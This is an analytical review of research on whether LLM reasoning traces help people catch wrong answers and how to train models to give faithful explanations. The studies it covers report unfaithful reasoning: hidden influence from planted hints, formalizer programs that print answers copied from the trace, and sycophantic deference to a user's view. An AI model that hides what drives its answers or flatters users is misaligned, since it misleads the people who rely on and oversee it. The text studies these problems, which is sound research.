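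They then gave 80 people with university degrees 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a trace up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the target if deleted. Participants also saw how the changed target sentence would begin.

Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the best participant scored 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did those who spent longer on a question. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but the most popular choice was right only 40% of the time.

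Participants were right much more often on DeepSeek-R1's traces (37.8%) than on Qwen3-32B's (20.9%). Guessing would give about 25%, and 80 people would be unlikely to score as low as 20.9% by chance, so something must have drawn them to the wrong sentences in Qwen3-32B's traces.

### Whether deleting a sentence reveals a reason

One of the questions suggests what it was. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Many readers would probably choose the option that restates the problem, including the length of each sprint, but the correct one of the four options is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

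Deleting the restatement changed nothing because the model could still get the length from the problem itself. Deleting the filler sentence made the model begin its next sentence differently, with "So first, maybe I should find". The test therefore showed what made the model state the length at that point in the text, not where it got the length.

People who ask for a reason usually want a claim that supports the conclusion, so that the conclusion would be in doubt if the claim were false. The length of a sprint is a reason in this sense, but "Let me break this down" isn't, because it makes no claim about James. The test also checks only whether deleting a sentence changes the next one, so it can record a change even if the model still reaches the same total of 540 metres. To find reasons in the ordinary sense, an experimenter could change the sprint length from 60 to 70 metres in both the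 problem and the trace and see whether the total changes.

The choice of problems may have widened this gap. Both models solved all 15 correctly, and models can often answer easy questions with little written reasoning. If the problem contains all the facts and the arithmetic is simple, much of what one sentence can change in the next is order and phrasing.

A different idea of what counts as a reason doesn't fully explain why Levy and colleagues' participants failed. The instructions told them to look for the sentence whose absence would change the target, and they saw the replacement. People who read traces to learn how a model arrives at its answers would also need to notice phrases that make no factual claim. Macar and colleagues found that a model given a hint wrote "wait" less often, which suggests that it reconsidered less.

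The experiment is good evidence that readers can't tell which sentences in a trace most affect what the model writes next, but weak evidence that they misidentify the facts an answer was based on. If the trace for the older man contained "Let me go through the findings in order" and "The ST segment is flat", the doctor could wrongly think the second sentence had more effect on what followed, and still be right that the ST segment counted towards the "yes".

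### Accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones

A doctor who misreads a model's reasoning trace might still use it to spot a wrong answer. Experimenters should measure appropriate reliance by counting the right answers people accept separately from the wrong answers they reject. An explanation that makes readers accept every answer would raise the first count and reduce the second to zero.

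Palod and colleagues describe earlier experiments with similar results. Bansal and colleagues (2021) showed that explanations made people agree with an AI system's recommendations more often, whether or not the system was right. Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when language models answered general-knowledge questions, explanations also made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues measure the danger with a quantity they call false trust:

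false trust = wrong answers that the reader accepts / all answers that the reader accepts

If the doctor accepts 50 of the model's answers and 20 of them are wrong, her false trust is 40%. The share of wrong answers she accepts is a different measure. If the model gave 25 wrong answers in total, that share is 80%.

### Five ways of presenting an answer

In one experiment, people judged whether DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam were correct. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow the subject matter but mostly could not solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

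The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups each saw the answer and a different kind of supporting text, which was either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with reasons the answer might be correct and reasons it might not be.

Palod and colleagues report each group's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and its recall, which is the share of right answers that the group accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, the share of wrong answers accepted follows from these two figures:

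wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

For the two-sided explanations, that is 0.677 × 0.409 / 0.591, or about 47%. The table gives the result for every group.

| What participants saw | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 53.3% | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 57.9% | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning summary | 55.4% | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
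| One-sided explanation | 56.2% | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 59.1% | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

The researchers also report the share of wrong answers accepted directly. In the same order, their figures are 54.2%, 54.0%, 51.0%, 58.0% and 46.9%. They differ from the figures above by up to about a percentage point, apparently because the tables count slightly different numbers of responses.

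Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People who read traces and people who read two-sided explanations both judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, at 47.3%, and between 40.9% and 43.9% in the other four groups.

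Traces made people accept more answers, but most of the additional ones were right. Compared with the answer-only group, readers of traces accepted about 15 percentage points more of the right answers and only 2 points more of the wrong ones. The researchers' own printed figures show no increase for wrong answers. Readers of summaries also did slightly better than the answer-only group at both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. The one-sided explanation led to the highest acceptance of wrong answers, but it raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

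Based on their percentages, the groups with traces and two-sided explanations each made 76 wrong judgements out of 192, but they made different mistakes. With traces, people rejected 23 right answers and accepted 53 wrong ones. With two-sided explanations, they rejected 31 right answers and accepted 45 wrong ones. If the doctor wrongly accepts a "no", a patient with heart disease may go untreated, while wrongly rejecting a "no" may only lead to an extra test. She might therefore prefer the two-sided explanation even though it wouldn't make her right more often.

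### How much 25 people per group can show

People accepted wrong answers 6 or 7 percentage points less often with two-sided explanations than with the answer alone, but this difference could easily be chance. Each group had 25 people who judged four wrong answers each, making about 100 judgements. When each group accepts roughly half of the wrong answers, the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. An experiment would need about 800 judgements per group, from 200 people, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

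Even these calculations are optimistic, because they treat every judgement as independent. Some people accept most answers and others reject most, so four judgements from one person carry less information than one judgement each from four people. Four of the eight problems were also the same for everyone, so half of all judgements of wrong answers concern the same two problems. One unusually convincing explanation could therefore shift a group's result.

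The experiment gives some evidence that traces make people accept more right answers. This result is a little firmer because the 15-point rise is about twice its standard error, though the same cautions apply. The evidence is not strong enough to rank the four kinds of explanation by how many errors people miss with each.

### What two-sided explanations contain

Asking for a two-sided explanation is like asking a reviewer for a paper's strengths and weaknesses before deciding whether to publish it. The argument against the answer can help only if it is stronger when the answer is wrong. In the one example Palod and colleagues reproduce, the model's answer to an integral is correct. The argument against it lists mistakes someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in an intermediate step, but none that the model is said to have made.

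A reader who can't do the integral learns little from this list, since someone could make similar mistakes on almost any problem. Such a text might simply make people more cautious, so that they accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Two-sided explanations did lower acceptance of both compared with one-sided ones, by 7 points for right answers and about 12 for wrong ones. If the larger drop for wrong answers held up in a bigger experiment, it would suggest that the arguments carried some real information.

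A generic argument against the model's "no" for the younger man would be that chest pain can have many causes. An argument more useful to the doctor would be that the younger man has a flat ST segment and that the model gave the opposite answer for an older man with the same findings.

### When readers find a trace helpful

Participants who found a trace helpful nearly always accepted its answer. The published percentages imply that they accepted about 43 of the 51 wrong answers with traces they rated helpful, but only 11 of the 49 with traces they rated unhelpful. Their ratings did not reliably indicate whether an answer was correct, since 45% of the traces they rated helpful led to a wrong answer, compared with 56% of those they rated unhelpful.

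Participants judged the answer before rating the trace, so this doesn't prove that the helpful traces persuaded them. Some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its answer. Either way, a doctor's sense that she has understood the model's reasoning gives her little reason to trust its answer.

### Preference and error detection

A judgement of "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't show whether a reader found the mistake. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) inserted a single error into some of GPT-5's solutions and asked fifty people, recruited in university classes, to point to the step that contained it. They presented each problem in six formats, and participants later named the format they preferred overall.

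| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms on correct solutions | Errors located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Chain of thought | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Chain chosen by majority vote among several | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| Plan followed by a solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| Series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| General template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

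The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was among the worst for locating errors. An ordinary chain of thought was the best for locating them and was also rated the easiest to understand. Lim and colleagues conclude that people's preferences among formats don't match how well they check answers with them.

Participants preferred the plan overall, but only by 13 votes to 11 over the format that was best for finding errors. When the researchers asked which format made errors easiest to locate, the top choices were the series of smaller problems, with 13 votes, and the chain of thought, with 10. Those were the two formats in which participants located over 90% of the errors. Readers seem to have known which formats helped them find mistakes, even if some preferred another format for other reasons.

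The false alarm rates are harder to interpret because they are based on so few judgements. Each participant judged each format once in this part of the study, and only some of those solutions were correct, so the rates of 7.7% and 20.8% correspond to about 2 false alarms in 26 judgements and 5 in 24. That is too few to establish a difference. The rates for locating errors also cover different mixes of tasks for different formats, because the researchers could insert errors into only two of the formats for questions about facts.

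Unlike the doctor, these readers could compare six solutions to the same short problem, some with errors and some without. The solutions averaged fewer than four steps, and every inserted error either contradicted something on the page or was a slip in arithmetic. The readers located 95.5% of these errors, but that doesn't mean people would notice when a model gives a patient's age too much weight.

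### Performance and self-assessment

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 559 people worked on ten logical reasoning problems like those in the American law school admission test. They could consult an AI system that was right on five of the ten. One group saw only the system's answers, another saw a summary of its reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. Afterward, participants estimated how many problems they had solved.

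| Group | Actual score out of 10 | Estimated score | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Reasoning summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
| Full reasoning trace | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The comparison between answers alone and summaries is the cleaner one because both groups used GPT-5. Summaries raised trust without improving scores. The summary group took 59 minutes on average, compared with 43 for the answer-only group, but spent part of that time on extra questions about the reasoning.

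The full traces came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's are not available. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but one model's reasoning may still have been more confusing or misleading. The full-trace group's lower score could therefore come from the length of the traces, their quality, or the extra step of pressing a button to see the answer.

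On average, participants in all three groups estimated their score at about eight out of ten, which was too high. The overestimate was largest with full traces, but only because that group scored lower. Within each group, people's estimates were barely related to their scores, with correlations of about 0.1 or less.

The researchers also asked for confidence after every problem and scored it with the Brier score:

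Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The score for each problem is the squared difference between a person's confidence, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who is 90% confident scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, and a person who reported 50% on every problem would score 0.25. The groups averaged 0.289 with answers alone, 0.296 with summaries and 0.342 with full traces, so by this measure their confidence was less useful than a constant 50%, and seeing the reasoning did not help. Hong and Roth's volunteers, who had to predict a model's answers, similarly gained far more confidence than accuracy when they read explanations.

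### Flawed reasons for a right answer

An explanation can contain an obvious mistake even when the answer is right. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, a fact-checking study presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) varied the reasoning and kept the answer the same. Sixty-eight people each read six answers to yes/no questions and decided whether to accept them. Half the answers came with sound reasoning and half with deliberately flawed reasoning.

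In the study's example, the model is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly answers that it isn't. The flawed version of the reasoning places Miami in California, then places it on the Atlantic and reaches the same answer. Across the study, people accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning.

Readers evidently noticed some of the flaws. These figures show that a bad explanation can make people trust a correct answer less. They don't show whether explanations help people catch wrong answers, because the answer about Miami was correct. Trusting an answer less because of a bad explanation may be sensible when the reader has no other evidence, but anyone who knows where Miami is can accept the answer and ignore the explanation.

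The researchers also ended some explanations with a sentence in which the model expressed certainty or doubt about its reasoning. People accepted 96% of answers with a confident sentence, 91% with no such sentence and 84% with a doubtful one. The 12-point difference between confidence and doubt was larger than the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning. The researchers assigned these sentences without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, so the sentences were no guide to its quality. It made no significant difference whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or only when the reader pressed a button.

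### Whether readers can check the answer

Some of these results look inconsistent because the readers differed in how well they could check the answers. People found nearly all the errors in Lim and colleagues' chains of thought, where they could redo the arithmetic. Palod and colleagues' participants accepted about half the wrong answers to problems that most of them could not solve. This fits two earlier papers that Lim and colleagues cite. Fok and Weld (2024) argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer, and Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that people verify only when it takes little enough effort.

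Before showing each answer, Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether they could solve the problem. When people said they knew the solution, the answer-only group judged 80.0% of answers correctly, more than any group given an explanation. When they thought they could solve it with more time, the two-sided group did best, at 64.0%, compared with 47.4% for the answer-only group. When they said they couldn't solve it, the group shown traces did best, at 58.9%, compared with 56.7% for two-sided explanations and 46.7% for the answer alone. These subgroups are small, so the rankings within them could easily change, but it makes sense that an explanation adds little for someone who already knows the answer.

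The doctor falls between these cases. She can check whether the older man's ST segment is flat and whether a flat ST segment is a sound medical reason for concern. She can't establish whether he has heart disease without further tests, and she can't see how much weight the model gave the finding. An explanation could help her catch a misread record or a false medical claim, but it would help much less if the answer were wrong and the stated reasons were all true.

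### How often the model is right

False trust also depends on the model's accuracy, even if readers behave in exactly the same way. Let c be the share of the model's answers that are right, R the share of right answers that readers accept, and W the share of wrong answers that they accept. Then

false trust = (1 − c)W / [cR + (1 − c)W]

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half the answers were right (c = 0.5), and people who read traces accepted 76% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 42%. If the model were right 90% of the time and people kept accepting answers at the same rates, false trust would fall to 0.055 / (0.684 + 0.055), or about 7%, even though readers were no better at spotting errors. False trust figures from different studies can therefore be compared only if the models were equally accurate.

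The model's accuracy also affects which type of explanation looks best. With the same acceptance rates and a model that is right 90% of the time, readers of traces would judge about 73% of answers correctly. Readers of two-sided explanations would judge about 66% correctly, because they are more cautious and would reject more right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time. If the model were right only 30% of the time, readers of two-sided explanations would do better, at about 57% compared with 54% for readers of traces. The two groups tied at 60.4% partly because the researchers chose to make half the answers wrong.

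They had good reason to make that choice, because an experiment with few wrong answers can't show much about whether people catch them. But people may accept answers more or less readily once they learn how reliable a model is. A doctor who has seen the heart disease model fail repeatedly might reject explanations that would have convinced her at first. None of these experiments followed people long enough to test this.

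### What the reader sees

These experiments use the word "explanation" for very different texts, including summaries and full traces. In Fernandes and colleagues' study, participants solved the problems themselves. Participants' scores were lower with full traces and unchanged with summaries. Palod and colleagues asked participants only to judge an answer, and participants judged correctly more often with full traces than with summaries. A long trace may distract someone who is trying to reason independently, but give someone who can't solve the problem more chances to notice that the model is having difficulty with it.

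In Sun and colleagues' study, replacing a sentence of doubt with one of confidence affected acceptance more than replacing flawed reasoning with sound reasoning. Palod and colleagues report that in Kim and colleagues' experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Readers can check an answer against a source outside the model, and they can tell from a contradiction that at least one statement is false.

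## Making explanations more faithful

Readers can rarely check whether an explanation describes how the model decided, even when they can check its facts. Developers can try to make explanations more faithful by building a system in which the written reasoning has to determine the answer, or by training a model so that its explanations do better on a test of faithfulness.

### Letting a program compute the answer

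*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that answers questions in two steps. A language model first translates the question into a program with comments in plain English. An interpreter, ordinary software that follows the program exactly, then runs it and returns the answer. In one example, a car park holds 3 cars and 2 more arrive. The model writes three questions as comments, about how many cars there were, how many arrived and how many there are now, with a line of code for each. The interpreter then adds the numbers.

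This is the strict pipeline of the e-SNLI experiments, p(e | x) · p(y | e), except that the interpreter replaces the second network. The term p(y | e) is 1 for the answer that program e produces and 0 for every other answer. With Codex, a model trained on code, the method was more accurate than an ordinary chain of thought on 9 of 10 sets of questions. The relative gains in accuracy ranged from 3.4% on planning tasks to 21.4% on questions about family relationships.

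The guarantee covers only the code. The interpreter ignores the comments, and in the main experiments nothing forced them to match the code. A doctor who can't program and reads only the comments is relying on model-written text without that guarantee.

### What the program leaves unexplained

Lyu and colleagues don't claim that the translation step is interpretable. For example, to answer whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes down the densities of a pear and water, and the interpreter compares them. A reader can inspect the comparison, but the program doesn't show where the model got the pear's density, or whether it picked a figure to suit an answer it already had.

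Suppose the heart disease model writes a program that returns "yes" for anyone over 60 with a flat ST segment. The doctor can see exactly how the older man's record led to "yes", but not why the model chose 60 or left out cholesterol. The model also writes a new program for each question, so her next patient's program may use a different age cutoff.

*Logic-LM* (2023), which describes a similar system for logic problems, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the translation is correct. That condition confuses faithfulness with accuracy, because a program based on a bad translation still shows how the system reached its answer, even though the answer is wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists small translation errors and lost information among the main weaknesses of these systems.

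A model may also solve the problem before it writes the program. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling, logic and planning puzzles. Although the prompts told the models to leave the solving to the program, 85% of the reasoning traces contained some of the solving, and 77% reached a complete answer. Most programs then computed the answer from scratch, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran (9%) took at least part of it from the trace, including 47 that just printed an answer without computing it.

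Such a program faithfully shows what the interpreter did, but it doesn't explain how the answer was reached. Anyone who read the program would notice this, but checking only its output would not reveal it. All 26 of these programs whose trace had the right answer passed that check, and all 19 whose trace had a wrong answer failed. Another 28 programs would be harder to spot because they searched for a solution, but in a way that favoured the answer already in the trace.

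Amonkar and colleagues largely prevented this by replacing names and times with placeholders, which the program filled in only when it ran. For two models on two scheduling datasets, this removed 97% of the solving from the traces without lowering accuracy. If the heart disease model couldn't see a patient's age, it would also have to write a rule that covered every age. But unlike a scheduling puzzle, a patient's record doesn't include the rules needed to reach an answer. The model would still have to supply a rule for what makes heart disease likely, and the doctor still wouldn't know where that rule came from.

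### Rewarding explanations that help prediction

Many decisions can't be written as a program, so other researchers train the model to explain itself better. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) turns a simulatability test into a training method by rewarding chains of thought that help a predictor guess the model's answer to a counterfactual input.

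In one version, the counterfactual input is the same question without a planted hint. Suppose the younger man's record includes the line about a senior cardiologist who believes he has heart disease. The model answers "yes" with the line and "no" without it. Another language model, the predictor, is given the chain of thought, the "yes" and the record that includes the line, and predicts the model's answer when the line is removed. If the chain of thought mentions only the ST segment, the predictor will probably answer "yes" and be wrong.

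Hase and Potts count a chain as faithful if the predictor predicts correctly. When no chain passes, the model being trained rewrites its chain to state that the hint influenced it, with up to ten attempts. A chain that claims an influence that didn't exist also fails, because the predictor then predicts a change that doesn't happen. The model can still defer to cardiologists, as long as it states this in its chain.

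Training makes the successful chains more likely and the failed ones less likely. Apart from a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite, it minimises

loss = −R log p(faithful chain and answer) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(unfaithful chain and answer))

The weight R depends on whether the chain helped or misled the predictor, compared with a predictor that saw only the answer. The training data also include many of the model's existing answers to the counterfactual inputs, to keep those answers stable.

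In the other version, a language model writes closely related questions, for example by changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts kept questions on which the trained model and the predictor disagreed, so the predictor couldn't succeed by giving its own answer.

### Better descriptions or different decisions

A model can improve on this kind of test by explaining its decisions better or by changing them. Its explanation for the younger man cited his chest pain, ECG and cholesterol, all of which the older man shares. After training, it might add that the younger man's age counted in his favour, which would describe the same decision better. Or it might start answering "no" for the older man too, and the original explanation would then fit both answers.

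The score rises either way, but a doctor who wants to understand the model she already uses needs the better description. Changing the model's decisions gives her a different model, possibly a worse one, since age does matter in heart disease. The change could be welcome, though, if the unmentioned factor were a patient's race.

Hase and Potts can partly separate the two because they also use a predictor that sees the model's answer but no chain. If that predictor improves as well, the answers themselves have become easier to predict. They trained gpt-oss-120b on questions about sentence pairs, two kinds of ethical judgement, and law. For the hints, they scored the predictor by its G-mean:

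G-mean = √(share of hint-driven answers it identifies × share of other answers it correctly clears)

The score of the predictor that saw the chain of thought rose by 31 to 48 points across the four datasets, while the score of the predictor without it stayed about the same, so the gain came from the text. On sentence pairs, the share of hint-driven answers that the predictor identified rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Those figures imply a rise of about 58 points in the score, more than the highest average gain, so they may describe a different run.

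With the related questions, the predictor's accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On sentence pairs and one set of ethical questions, the chain became more useful to the predictor. On the other two datasets, the predictor also improved without the chain, so the gain came from the answers becoming more predictable.

The distinction can be hard to draw even when the answer stays the same. In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks it wasn't. Before training, the model agreed with her and wrote that the act was minor. After training, it wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would answer "yes", but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." Its answer was still "no". The new chain of thought is much more informative. But a chain of thought can influence the answer,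 so the trained model may now work out its own view and then defer, which the original model may never have done. The new chain of thought could therefore be faithful to the trained model without accurately describing how the original model reached its answer.

### Where the training carried over

The gains carried over to hints the models had not seen in training. On MMLU exam questions with unseen hints, the G-mean for Qwen3-235B rose from 35% to 70%. After training on MMLU questions with hints, a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, improved by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets, one of them medical. Qwen3-235B also scored 25 points higher with training than with the best of several prompts asking for faithful reasoning.

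Rewriting the chains worked better than reinforcement learning that only rewarded successful ones. It reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, compared with more than ten hours for reinforcement learning, and barely changed the average chain's length (133 words, down from 137). Models can evidently acknowledge a hint without writing more, which is further evidence against Zaman and Srivastava's suggestion that tight length limits cause much of the omission.

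The training worked poorly for hints *against* an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. Their G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%, while the G-mean for hints in favour of an answer rose from 34% to 72%. Training on hints also didn't improve explanations for related questions, and training on related questions didn't improve explanations for hints. Patients' records seldom contain a line recommending an answer, so the 2-point gain is probably a better guide for the doctor than the 35-point headline figure.

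### Matching what the answer and explanation rely on

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) trained models on post-hoc explanations instead. Like CC-SHAP, their measure compares how much each input word contributed to the answer with how much it contributed to the explanation. To make the measure fast enough for training, they mainly used LIME, which hides random sets of words and estimates each word's importance from the changes in the output.

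They then ranked the words by importance for each text and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / [m(m² − 1)]

Here m is the number of words and dᵢ is the difference between word i's two ranks. Suppose the model's answer for the younger man relied on his age most, then his ST segment, chest pain and cholesterol. If the explanation relied on them in the same order but with the first two swapped, ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. If it relied on chest pain most, then cholesterol, age and the ST segment, ρ = 1 − 96/60 = −0.6.

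For each question, the researchers sampled five explanations and took the ones with the highest and lowest ρ. They used direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. Including the lower-scoring explanation was essential. When they trained the larger model only on the best explanations, its average score fell from 0.182 to 0.107.

The table shows the average scores for two Llama models on common-sense questions (ECQA) and school science questions (ARC-Easy). In the middle column, the trained model explains the original model's answers.

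| Model and questions | Original answers and explanations | Original answers, trained explanations | Trained answers and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ECQA | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ECQA | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ARC-Easy | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |

The middle column keeps the original model's decisions fixed, so it shows whether the explanations themselves improved. For the 8B model, most or all of the gain remains, so its explanations did improve on this measure. Most of the 3B model's gain disappears, which means much of it depended on a change in how the model's answers used the input, even though its accuracy changed by no more than 1.5%.

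When the trained models both answered and explained, their scores also rose by about 10% to 14% on two sets of questions they hadn't trained on. When the answers came from the original model, the results were mixed, and the 8B model's scores fell on one of these sets.

The gains mostly did not carry over to other ways of measuring a word's importance. Models trained with LIME scores barely improved when scored with layer integrated gradients, which tracks how sensitive the output is to each word, and vice versa. The two methods picked the same best explanation out of five only about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%, the same agreement expected from random rankings. Admoni and colleagues nevertheless describe the methods as agreeing moderately.

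This makes it hard to call the gain an improvement in faithfulness. If two measures of what the model relied on disagree this much, at least one is a poor guide to which explanation is best. Training on either could teach the model to exploit that measure's flaws. The researchers reply that their models also improved on cosine similarity, which they hadn't trained on. But cosine similarity compares the same LIME scores, so any errors in those scores would affect it too.

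### Training on one-word explanations

In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) built their training explanations from attribution scores. They hid each word of an input in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell. The word with the largest effect became the training explanation. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, that word might be "hate".

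Two Tulu-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, were trained to judge the sentiment of social media posts, classify sentence pairs and sort news by topic. An explanation passed if hiding the word it named changed the model's answer. The table shows the results when the model simply names the word.

| Model and task | Passed before training | Passed after training | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
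|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, sentiment | 12.0% | 30.0% | 73.7% | 80.4% |
| 7B, sentence pairs | 19.9% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| 7B, news topics | 24.8% | 19.9% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
| 13B, sentiment | 14.0% | 25.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| 13B, sentence pairs | 17.7% | 29.9% | 81.4% | 65.3% |
| 13B, news topics | 18.5% | 28.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

A pass rate of 30% is less bad than it looks, because most answers don't depend on any single word, and even the explanations built for training passed only 30% to 34% of the time on sentiment.

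The accuracy figures are more worrying. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop, but accuracy on news topics fell by about 22 points in both models. Their examples trained the models only to write explanations, and they mixed in some of the models' original training data to preserve other skills, but the training still clearly changed the models' answers. If a model becomes less certain of its answers, hiding almost any word will change them more often, so its explanations will pass more often even if the words it names are no better. This can't fully explain the results, since the 7B model's pass rate on news topics fell along with its accuracy. To measure the effect, an experimenter could hide random words, or have the trained model explain the original model's answers.

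Of the explanation styles, naming the word transferred best to new tasks. Training the 13B model on sentiment raised its pass rate by 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics. When allowed to name several words, it passed 43.5% of the time on sentiment, up from 23.4%. Training in this style also helped when the model had to rewrite a sentence to reverse its own answer. But models trained to rewrite sentences or to black out words struggled on new tasks.

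### Rewarding a mention only when the word mattered

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned the word-insertion test into a reward in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. In their illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model answers that he did it to be helpful. When the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model answers that he wanted to take credit. Its explanation of the new answer gets a reward of 1 if it mentions "secretly" and 0 if it doesn't. If an inserted word doesn't change the answer, the rewards are reversed.

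The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations. They measured φ, the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned that word. When the inserted words were random, φ rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The paper also reports large gains when the insertion was a user's opinion, but the scores it lists are identical to those from a different experiment, so they may be an error.

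Training models to say "yes" or "no" when asked whether a word had changed their answer produced similar correlations. But these models still didn't mention the words in their explanations, so learning to detect an influence apparently doesn't teach a model to report it.

The researchers report that the gains from the reward carried over to two datasets not used in training. Transfer between kinds of insertion was much weaker. Llama trained on random words reached 0.178 on user opinions, but Qwen showed no such effect. Training on user opinions didn't help with random words.

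Siegel and colleagues showed that φ depends on the share of inserted words that are influential, which the researchers here set at half. With that split, a model that mentions 77% of the influential words and 23% of the others would score 0.54. With one influential word for every hundred others, the same model would score about 0.13, and only about 3% of the words it mentioned would be influential. A balanced dataset is sensible for training, because otherwise a model could do well by never mentioning anything. But a score on balanced data gives little information about how far a reader could trust a given mention.

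Cheah and colleagues recorded which words changed the original model's answers and used those records as fixed labels throughout training. They warn that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards these labels, but they didn't measure the drift. Running the original and trained models on the same pairs of inputs would show how many answers changed and whether the same words still changed them.

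### The case for optimising self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train for self-consistency in general. Ordinary training scores each answer separately. The model's explanation for the younger man looks fine by that standard, and the problem appears only beside its answer for the older man. Pres and colleagues therefore propose adding a score C for a whole group of inputs and outputs:

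maximise: ordinary training score + λ × average of C(x₁, y₁, …, xₙ, yₙ)

In the simplest case, C is 0 if the outputs are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. One of the outputs can be the model's explanation of its own behaviour. This approach is useful mainly because a developer can often check consistency without knowing the right answers. Judging whether two replies contradict each other is also easier than writing a consistent reply, so language models could do much of the judging.

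Training can improve the score by changing either the explanation or the behaviour, and Pres and colleagues treat these as separate aims. Self-description training changes the explanation to match the behaviour, while self-alignment training changes the behaviour to match the explanation. They expect each to help the other, since a model that behaves more regularly should be easier to describe. For the doctor's purpose, though, a developer would have to keep the decisions fixed, or at least measure how much they changed.

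Consistency training can also spread the wrong behaviour. Pres and colleagues cite experiments by Africa and Mani (2026) in which it made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. They also accept that consistency may reduce accuracy on some tasks, but think a model that people can audit could be worth that loss in high-stakes settings.

Pres and colleagues also warn that a model can score well without being useful, for instance by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. A heart disease model that answered "no" for every patient, and explained that it always answers "no", would be perfectly consistent, and its explanations would be faithful. For this reason, they want ordinary training for helpful answers to continue alongside consistency training, but they leave open how to balance the two.

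## Using explanations when decisions affect people

Training can raise an explanation's score on a particular test, but whether the explanation is good enough depends on how it is used. Suppose a bank uses a language model to approve or refuse loan applications. The model refuses one applicant and explains that her income is low for the size of the loan and that she has been in her job for only eight months. Both statements are true, but the model would have approved an identical application from a different postcode.

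### A refused loan

A loan officer who uses the explanation to check the refusal before confirming it needs statements she can compare with the application and the bank's lending rules. These statements can help her even if they played no part in the model's answer. If the explanation gives the applicant's income as €1,800 a month and the payslip shows €2,800, the officer has found a mistake. She is more likely to be misled when every statement is true, because nobody can look up whether this applicant would repay, and sensible reasons can make a bad refusal look sound.

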